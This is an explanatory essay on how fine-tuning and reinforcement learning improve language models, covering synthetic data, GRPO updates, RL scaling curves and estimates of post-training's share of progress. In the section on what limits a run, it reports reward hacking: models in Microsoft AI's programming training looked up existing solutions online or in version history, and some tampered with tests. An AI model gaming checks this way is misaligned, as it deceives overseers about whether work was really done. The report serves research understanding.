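Gekhman and colleagues showed the model each fact in one short question and answer. Pretraining text repeats important facts in many forms, and Yang's thesis tests whether artificial repetition can do the same for a small collection of documents. The collection was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. In Yang's method, EntiGraph, a model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how pairs and triples of them are related. GPT-4 used this method to turn the collection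 into 455 million tokens, about 350 times its original length. Yang then trained the Llama 3 8B base model on the new text for two passes. This training was closer to mid-training than to SFT because it used the ordinary next-token loss on all the text rather than on answers alone.

Accuracy without access to the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly. Before any of this training, the model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages in the documents, so training on the synthetic text achieved about 80% of the gain from lookup. Combining that training with lookup raised accuracy to 62.6%. Yang repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writing the synthetic text instead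 of GPT-4 and found the same rate of improvement from a lower starting point, so the gain did not come only from GPT-4's own knowledge.

Rewriting adds no information, so it may seem odd that it helps. Yang's explanation is that a document may link A to B in one place and B to C in another, and a model that memorizes both sentences can still fail to connect A with C. The synthetic text spells out the connection. In a simplified mathematical version, where each new text picks a random pair and states their relation if a chain of known relations joins them, the share of relations that the model has learned after t texts is about

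p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) (1 − a_k)^t)

where p is the share that the documents state directly, C depends on how many pairs any chain can reach, and μ(k) is the share of pairs that the model picks up at rate a_k. The curve fits Yang's results closely. It also levels off, at p + C, once the text has spelled out everything that the documents imply.

The method's gains vary. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own paraphrases and raised its score by up to 16.6 points on the same collection of articles. Training on paraphrases of an anatomy textbook raised its score on a standard anatomy test by at most 3.0 points, while letting it look up passages in the textbook raised the score by 12.6. They suspect that the article questions closely match the articles, whereas the anatomy test was not written from the textbook.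 Practical uses are probably more like the anatomy case. For facts that change often, a search tool is usually safer, since the developer can update it without changing the model's weights.

### Forgetting and the limits set by pretraining

The drop from 95.6% to 55.8% in Gekhman's experiment is a case of catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier training text into the new data. Yang used replay, and Kotha and colleagues used it for 10% of their tokens.

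Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting as part of a larger study, *EvoLM*, in which they trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and varied one stage at a time. In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model went through 50 billion tokens of mid-training and then one pass of SFT on 100,000 mathematics examples. With only mathematical text in mid-training, it solved 19.3% of a set of school word problems. When 1.6, 8 or 16 billion of those tokens were replaced with general text, it solved 16.2%, 21.0% and 15.2%, respectively. The scores don't consistently rise or fall as the amount of general text increases, which suggests that some of the differences are noise. Without any mid-training, the same SFT run produced a score of only 6.0%, and noise can't explain a gap that large.

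The size of the pretraining run mattered as well. The scores below are for mathematics problems after identical mid-training and SFT:

| Pretraining tokens | 1-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| 160 billion | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| 320 billion | 14.1% | not reported |

Doubling the larger model's pretraining almost doubled what it could do after the same fine-tuning run. The smaller model gained little from extra pretraining, and Qi and colleagues put saturation at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

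SFT also saturates. With 100,000 examples, accuracy on mathematics stopped rising after about eight passes. On other problems, such as logic and code, it peaked after two to four passes and then fell. Adding more examples, up to 400,000, kept improving the mathematics scores but did not reliably help elsewhere. The study used very small models by current standards and covered mathematics and reasoning rather than conversation or tool use. The numbers may not carry over to a large model, though LIMO's comparison of two Qwen versions points the same way at 32 billion parameters.

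More pretraining can make fine-tuning harder. Qi and colleagues cite work by Springer and colleagues (2025), who call this catastrophic overtraining. As pretraining goes on, a change of the same size to the model's weights does more damage. At first the base model improves faster than this damage grows. Eventually the damage can outgrow the improvement, and a base model with a lower loss becomes a worse model after fine-tuning. The evidence for this in EvoLM is only weak. When pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter model grew from 80 to 320 billion tokens, the share of non-mathematical problems it could solve in 16 attempts after SFT fell from 55.7% to 54.4%. A lower learning rate makes the weight changes smaller and can cancel the effect, but a model can't learn some tasks without large changes.

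## What reinforcement learning adds

RL with a verifier removes the rough ceiling that a teacher sets in distillation, because the model learns from its own graded attempts.

### One update, step by step

Many of the developers who publish their methods use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each task, the model writes a group of rollouts, and the verifier gives each one a score r. The training program then works out how much better or worse each rollout did than the rest of its group:

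a_i = (r_i − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and gets one right. The scores are a single 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 ÷ 0.331, or about −0.38. The program then adjusts the model's weights to raise

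J = (1/T) Σ a_i ln p(y_i,t | task, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token t of every rollout i, and T is the total number of tokens. This is close to the SFT objective, except that SFT treats all its examples as equally good. Here the correct attempt counts for 2.65, and the wrong ones count negatively, so their tokens become less likely.

Every token in a rollout gets the same a_i, so if the correct attempt included a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Over many rollouts these errors tend to average out, because detours also appear in wrong attempts, while the steps that lead to right answers appear mostly in correct ones.

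Real runs also correct for stale rollouts, because the model has usually changed a little since it wrote them. The program divides each token's current probability by its probability at the time of writing, and limits how much this ratio can influence the update. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on its first in-house reasoning model, describes taking five gradient steps before sending new weights to the generators, and discarding any rollout more than 40 gradient steps old.

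If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and every a_i is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although generating the rollouts used compute. Khatri and colleagues leave these groups out of the calculation and permanently drop any problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the level that performance approached in their runs. Microsoft AI first samples 16 rollouts for a problem and continues to the full 128 only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. It then trains on the problem only if the pass rate for the whole group is between 10% and 80%.

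### How much a grade can teach

A pass-or-fail grade tells the model most when the result is hardest to predict. If the model solves a task with probability p, one grade carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The table gives this figure for several values of p, along with the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts and so produces an update.

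| Chance of solving the task | Bits per grade | Mixed results in 8 rollouts | Mixed results in 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% | 72% |

Larger groups make hard tasks usable, but in this example they take 16 times as much compute per task. A better base model has the same effect without the extra compute because it starts with a higher p.

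The formula doesn't include the length of the rollout, so longer rollouts spread the same bit over more tokens. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares this with pretraining in an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on RL's inefficiency. In pretraining, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 once the model knows which tokens are common, and to about 3 late in training, when the context makes most tokens easy to guess. Ord assumes that the first reasoning models wrote at least 10,000 tokens per rollout, which gives them less than 0.0001 bits per token. For rollouts of a million tokens, the figure is below 0.000001. Ord concludes that the move to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

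RL clearly works, but Ord suggests that it improves a narrower range of abilities than pretraining does. Pretraining text covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, while an RL run covers the tasks that the developer chose. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made them worse at learning another. If language models follow this pattern, higher scores in mathematics and programming are weaker evidence of ability in other areas than they used to be. Microsoft AI's results give this hypothesis mixed support. Adding mathematics and science problems to an RL run on software tasks improved the model's work with software and tools, but the software tasks did not affect its performance in mathematics and science.

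*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts Ord's count but argues that RL can still improve a model quickly. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect success in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Even ten updates can bring a clear gain, whereas ten updates of pretraining would achieve almost nothing. The essay's explanation is that most pretraining tokens have little to do with any given task, so the corrections for them act as noise, while every RL grade concerns the task itself. RL still has few bits to work with, so it can make only changes that need few bits, and it could not teach a model English from nothing. Mid-training matters partly because it brings the model close enough to the wanted behavior for RL to cover the rest.

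The essay also points out that repeated SFT on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than RL, although SFT corrects every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote the tokens itself. The only new information is which rollouts passed, and RL uses that too. For a single task, the first SFT update on the successes points, on average, in the same direction as an RL update. RL may work better because it also uses the failures and generates fresh rollouts as the model changes. The point about relevance is still good, and Ord's essay acknowledges it.

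Another reply is that a rollout can yield more than one bit. A verifier can give partial credit, such as for passing seven tests out of ten, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. A process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning, can also separate a useful step from a detour. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared five kinds of reward on a 3-billion-parameter model with equal compute budgets. The rewards ranged from a plain right-or-wrong grade to a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, whose own computation counted toward the budget. The best run with each reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on two sets of 250 mathematics problems. Chance alone produces errors of about two points on a test of this size, so the experiment did not show that any of the rewards was better than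 the others. It also gave the richer rewards little opportunity to help, because answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The case for richer rewards is stronger when a rollout runs to a million tokens.

Developers could also assign credit within a rollout by training a value function, which estimates partway through how likely the attempt is to succeed. A sudden rise or fall in the estimate then shows which step mattered. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, value functions do worse than GRPO-style methods on language models, but Khatri and colleagues cite VAPO, a method that uses a value function and outperforms GRPO. *RLP* (2025) instead brings RL into pretraining. The model reasons before it predicts the next piece of ordinary text, and its reward depends on how good the prediction is. Because the prediction can be compared with the actual text,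 this method needs no verifier and gives a reward far more often than once per long task.

### How the gains grow with compute

The information count gives an upper limit on what a model could learn, so measuring how performance rises over a run is more useful. Khatri and colleagues found that one curve describes this well:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of RL, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as C grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic compute scale.

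The best-known test of the curve is a 100,000 GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, then continued the run to 100,000. The new results followed the prediction closely. Fitting the whole run gives A = 0.655, a difference within the margin of error of about 0.02 suggested by three repeated runs at a smaller scale. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to the same first half, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve also held for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with one-sixth of the RL compute.

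With B = 1.70, a run has made 76% of its eventual gain once it has used twice Cmid, 91% at four times Cmid, and 97% at eight times. A fairly short run can therefore achieve most of the gain possible with a given recipe, and extending it soon stops being worthwhile unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

Several changes raised the ceiling, A. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher A, as did larger batches and a larger model. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, because the generators and trainers had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Other choices, such as how to divide by the spread of the scores, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. But these effects don't simply add up, since once Khatri and colleagues had combined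 the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, undoing any one of them hardly changed A.

Khatri and colleagues found this ceiling for one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. They trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems and added compute by repeating them, so part of the plateau may come from a lack of new problems. The test also covers only a doubling of compute, on problems of the same kind as those in training.

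Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* covers a much wider range of compute and finds poor returns from scaling RL. The evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, giving the model 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, showing that the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

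Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step takes 1,000 times more thinking compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking, so matching the step with RL alone would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. At first, RL could still improve models with little extra compute because it started so small. If RL grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected that RL would stop providing gains for little extra compute after it grew by another factor of 10 or 100.

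The million-fold figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as thinking, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects more broadly that the slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute scale OpenAI had left unlabeled, and that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. Ord has a partial answer about the labels, since OpenAI later published a version with relative compute marked. The objection about algorithms is harder to answer, because in the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost of training.

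The low information content of a grade can't by itself explain Ord's slope. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining at every point, its line on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. The line would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training continued. Longer rollouts could have that effect. If the average rollout grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more updates.

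The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. ScaleRL's curve goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with about five times more compute, since the ratio is 16^(1/B). This is far steeper than Ord's line, but the curve levels off at about 65% on a fixed set of problems. OpenAI's line spans two models, so it also reflects anything else the company changed between them. A long, shallow climb may plausibly consist of several short, steep ones, each starting when the developer adds something new.

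MAI-Thinking-1 fits that reading. The model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and it was not trained on reasoning by other models before RL. Microsoft AI reports near log-linear gains over thousands of updates, meaning that each doubling of the number of updates added roughly the same number of points. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. During RL, Microsoft AI raised the limit on rollout length in steps from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, moved to newer versions of the base model, and restarted after several failures. It also had more than 5 million mathematics, science and programming problems, about 100 times as many as Khatri and colleagues. The gains were less steady relative to compute than to the number of updates, because later updates used longer rollouts.

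Two further studies from 2026 ask how to spend a given amount of RL compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split the total number of rollouts into

C = B_p × n × M

where B_p is the number of problems per update, n the number of rollouts per problem and M the number of updates. In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the best n rose with the budget and then stopped rising. On easy problems it leveled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. B_p mattered much less. On hard problems, the extra rollouts helped the model find rare successes, as the table above would suggest. The best n leveled off earlier there, which Cheng and colleagues see as a limit set by the base model and the fixed set of problems.

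Wilhelm and Kao measured compute in arithmetic operations rather than rollouts and calculated the share used to update the model. With simple rewards, the runs that reached the highest reward used about 72% of their compute on updates. With a process reward model, the figure was about 44%, partly because scoring also used compute. The run with the highest reward did not always have the best test score, so the right split depends on what the developer wants to improve. They tested only one model family, with few repeated runs.

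The choice of measure also affects how predictable RL looks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They could not reliably predict the average game score at higher compute, but they could predict an Elo rating, calculated by checking which of two agents did better on the same level, for up to 100 times more compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the earlier agent about four times in five. The agents were small networks that learned from scratch, so these results are not direct evidence about language models. However, a pass rate must flatten as it nears 100%, while an Elo rating has no maximum, so some of the flattening in language-model studies may come from using pass rates. Zheng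 and colleagues also found that the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

### What limits a run

A run can fail well before it reaches any ceiling, because the update makes rewarded behavior more likely even when the reward was a mistake. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and the verifier wrongly passes another 1% of its attempts. Half of the attempts the update reinforces are then wrong. Dividing by the spread makes this worse, because a lone pass in a group of 128 gets an a_i of +11.3 even if the model got it by luck. A minimum pass rate like Microsoft AI's has the useful side effect of excluding such groups.

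Some errors come from the answer key. Microsoft AI checked for these when its strongest solver rarely got the official answer to a problem. It showed a judge model the official answer and the solver's most common answer, without revealing which was which, and dropped the problem if the judge chose the solver's. It also rewrote multiple-choice questions, because a model can answer them correctly by guessing.

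Other errors come from the model earning reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Microsoft AI built its programming tasks from real changes to public software, so the solutions already existed. Models searched for them on the internet or in the project's version history, and some tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading, but says some ways of cheating remain. A rising reward therefore doesn't prove that the model is improving, and Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

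RL also tends to make a model's answers more alike. If all its attempts at a task become nearly the same, they get the same grade and the updates stop. Researchers track this through entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities. Microsoft AI aimed for an entropy of 0.3, about as uncertain as a choice among 1.35 equally likely tokens, and controlled it by adjusting the limit on the probability ratio. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the limit mainly holds back unusual choices. The program loosened the limit when entropy fell below the target and tightened it when entropy rose above the target.

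No setting suits every task. Cheng and colleagues found that runs on easy problems needed an explicit reward for variety, or the model settled too early on a few ways of answering. On hard problems, the same reward made training unstable, and removing it improved results.

Instability can end a run. In the early runs by Khatri and colleagues, training broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's rollouts were exceeding the length limit. At Microsoft AI, small numerical differences between the generators and the trainers sometimes built up until performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had entered the weights many updates before it became visible. Microsoft AI instead used SFT to train a fresh mid-trained model on about a million good rollouts, then resumed RL from there.

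Even a stable run needs a supply of suitable tasks. For programming, Microsoft AI started from 102 million proposed changes to public code and kept 4.87 million that had tests and a linked description of the problem. An AI agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these. Only 745,452 had tests that failed before the change and passed after it, and 265,617, or 5.5% of the 4.87 million, passed the final checks. Microsoft AI also generated more than 130,000 synthetic tasks that use other tools. As the model improves, it stops learning from problems that it nearly always solves. To keep a run going, a developer has to find harder tasks that a program can still grade, and the run's GPU-hours don't include that work.

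## How much of recent progress came from fine-tuning

Until late 2026, outsiders had little basis for estimating how much of a model's ability came from training after pretraining, because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on November 22. Anthropic followed on December 4 with its own losses and AECI scores for both companies' models. If two models have the same loss but different scores, the most likely explanation is what their developers did after pretraining.

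### Models with nearly equal loss

机器之心 reproduces these figures from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
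| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage points out, so the table doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted text better than GPT-4o. Scores are also safest to compare within one company, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the public setup.

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of what such a small difference is worth. It was a larger pretrained model without the long reasoning of o1 and o3. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 would add less than one point, which leaves about 21 of the 22 points to explain. o3 also beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite having a worse loss.

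Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The index puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, each with a margin of error of one to two points.

None of this proves that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, but the company keeps the family tree secret, and the report's version is explicitly a best guess. Loss is an average, and two base models can reach the same average by being good at different things. A developer could add better mathematical text to pretraining without changing the loss on OpenAI's code, and the new base model might then respond much better to RL. Ye and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained two generations of Qwen on the same 817 examples. If OpenAI improved the base model between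 GPT-4o and o3 without changing its loss on the test text, fine-tuning added fewer than 21 points.

Technical choices can also change the loss without affecting the finished model much. Kaplan's examples, according to 机器之心, include how quickly the developer lowers the learning rate near the end of pretraining, whether the model trains on a second objective at the same time, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. A loss difference of a few thousandths may therefore mean very little.

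Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the common name for an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 2.9 points higher than the original. Neither version had the extended thinking mode that Anthropic introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this gain is closer to a pure effect of fine-tuning than the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. It is also small enough that measurement error could account for much of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored another 7.6 points higher, but it could also think for longer before answering.

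### An estimate from open models

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems, because anyone can download the base model and measure its loss. Ivanov took every reasoning model with a known base model and an ECI score, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. The remaining 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula to them:

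ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss is measured on the base model and the score on the finished model. All the test text was newer than the models' training data. The coefficient c is the expected difference in score between two models released a year apart whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

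By Epoch's formula, a 6.9-point gain could raise a model's expected score from 33% to 67% on a benchmark with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, or from 43% to 57% on one with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's. Ivanov calculates that the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. The 6.9-point gain is 52% of one year's rise, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

The coefficient covers everything that changed with time and did not show up in the loss, so it does not show that fine-tuning supplied half of the progress. Newer models may think for longer, and their base models may have seen more useful text in mid-training. Some of their developers also distill stronger models. Distillation is fine-tuning, but part of what it transfers may come from better pretraining at another company.

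The estimate also omits the first jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, which was probably the largest single gain from RL, because all 19 models in the regression are reasoning models. The 6.9 figure is an average over those 19 models, some of them small, while the 13.3 figure follows only the models that set records. The first is therefore not strictly a part of the second, and the remaining 48% is not an estimate of what pretraining contributed.

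Within those limits the result is fairly stable. It hardly changes with the kind of text used to measure loss, and 52% stayed within the margin of error when Ivanov restricted the data further, for example to models from a single developer. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that fine-tuning's share was much higher at OpenAI, at least for a time.

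### Compute-equivalent gain

An earlier attempt to measure these gains used training compute as the common unit. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C₀ scores as well with the technique as an ordinary model trained with compute C₁, then

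compute-equivalent gain = C₁ ÷ C₀

An experiment at OpenAI gives a simple conversion. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned a second copy to judge whether a solution was right. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the second picked one. Together they did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. OpenAI had pretrained both sizes of GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule C ≈ 6ND gives

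C₀ = 6 × (6 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

C₁ = 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

and a compute-equivalent gain of about 29.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey predates the first reasoning models, and it covers prompting, tools and ways of choosing among answers as well as fine-tuning.

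The measure works best on one benchmark at a time. A run that teaches a model school mathematics might have a gain of 29 on mathematics problems and a gain of 1, meaning no improvement, on translation. The measure can't be calculated when no ordinary model of any size reaches the score, because the formula then has no value for C₁.

The small model in this example also uses more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. Writing 100 solutions with it takes more than three times as much compute as writing one with the large model, even before the second model judges them. This problem matters more for recent models.

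### Training and longer thinking

Reasoning models raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason, according to Epoch AI. But developers increased both RL and the length of the models' reasoning in the same few months, so the trend alone can't show how much each contributed, as Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis.

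In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the gain from RL from the gain from longer thinking. Ord compared a model without reasoning training to a reasoning model that gives answers of about the same length. The difference in their performance is the gain from RL, and any further improvement when the reasoning model writes at full length is the gain from thinking. Ord concluded that most of the improvement came from longer thinking.

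A developer pays for RL once for all users, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. If most of the gain comes from longer thinking, improving the scores makes the product more expensive to run.

The size of each share depends on the order of the comparison, though. Suppose a model solves these percentages of a set of problems (the numbers are invented):

| | 1,000 tokens per answer | 20,000 tokens per answer |
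|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 35% |
| After RL | 40% | 80% |

If we add RL first, as Ord does, RL accounts for 10 of the 50 points gained and longer answers account for 40. If we add longer answers first, they account for 5 points and RL accounts for 45. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain appears only when the model has both RL and longer answers. Ord's conclusion is therefore a good description of what a user has to pay for, but a poor reason to think that a developer could have skipped RL and let the old model write longer answers.

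Epoch AI's essay on the inference cost burden gives a different reply: the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly after the first model reaches it. That first model may need a lot of reasoning, but later models need fewer tokens, and developers find cheaper ways to produce each one. The high cost of a new capability may therefore last only a short time.

GPT-5, for example, did better than o3 with far fewer tokens, so an ability that required long thinking in April 2025 required much less in August. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so fine-tuning is the most likely source of most of that saving. In a comparison at launch, like Ord's, o3's original score would appear to come mainly from thinking, but more of it would be attributed to training if the comparison were made a few months later at a fixed number of tokens.

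Falling costs at a fixed score don't rule out that progress depends on more thinking, because users move on to harder tasks, and the newest models may still need more thinking for those. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title, and a reader's comment there proposes a test. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles and the cost of an attempt also doubles, the model costs the same per hour of human work as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, some of the progress comes from using more and more thinking. However, the test is about whether the progress can last, and a model could pass it even if most of its gains came from thinking, as long as thinking stayed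 cheap relative to human labor.

It is reasonable here to count thinking that a model learned through RL as part of fine-tuning's contribution. Users of o3 got the RL training and the thinking together. But it would be a mistake to credit fine-tuning with gains that come only from running the same weights at a higher effort setting, as GPT-5 pro's probably do.

### The change in 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and losses changed little over the next three years apart from GPT-4.5. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 and an unreleased model at 0.732. The geometric mean of the probability given to the right next token was about 40% for GPT-4o and is about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because these probabilities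 multiply over a passage, GPT-6.2 Astra would typically give the right 20 tokens in a row about 17 times the probability that GPT-4o did.

Cotra and colleagues at METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models and found that the slope changes in February 2026. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. They calculated a sevenfold speed-up, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend. A wide range is expected with so few models after the change.

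Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching jump in capability, although a base model that predicts text much better should make a better finished model. The table's conversion from loss to score also fails here. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141, which should have added about 50 points at GPT-4.5's rate of 10 points per 0.028. The actual gain was 27 points, from 149 to 176.4, including whatever fine-tuning added. The method worked for a loss difference of 0.002 but not for one this large, so we can't use it to estimate fine-tuning's share in 2026.

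METR researchers suggested an explanation for the mismatch on December 5. According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich think that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. The capability indexes reward both abilities, because models can write as much as they need, while pretraining loss measures only prediction. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens up to the end of 2025 and mainly in prediction afterward. The overall score could then rise at a steady rate even though the source of the gains changed. This is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but it fits the figures for o1 and o3 well. If it is right, fine-tuning's share of the gains at OpenAI fell in 2026, though the gains did not slow.

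A backlog is perhaps the plainest explanation for why the loss fell faster. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for about two years to train a larger base model successfully, then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also acquired a lot of computing power in the meantime, which it could use for several larger runs in succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That is long enough for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months.

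gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It makes a prediction, too: a company can work through a backlog only once, so the loss should fall more slowly after the delayed improvements are in place. If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research, the fall should continue. The published record is too short to tell. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, and that would help, because it would separate larger runs from better methods.

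The sharp bend could also be partly an artifact of the measurement. Ord raises this concern because OpenAI's test text is code. A developer that moved more code into pretraining would lower its loss on a code test by more than its general ability had improved. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the chart, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the body of test text is small.

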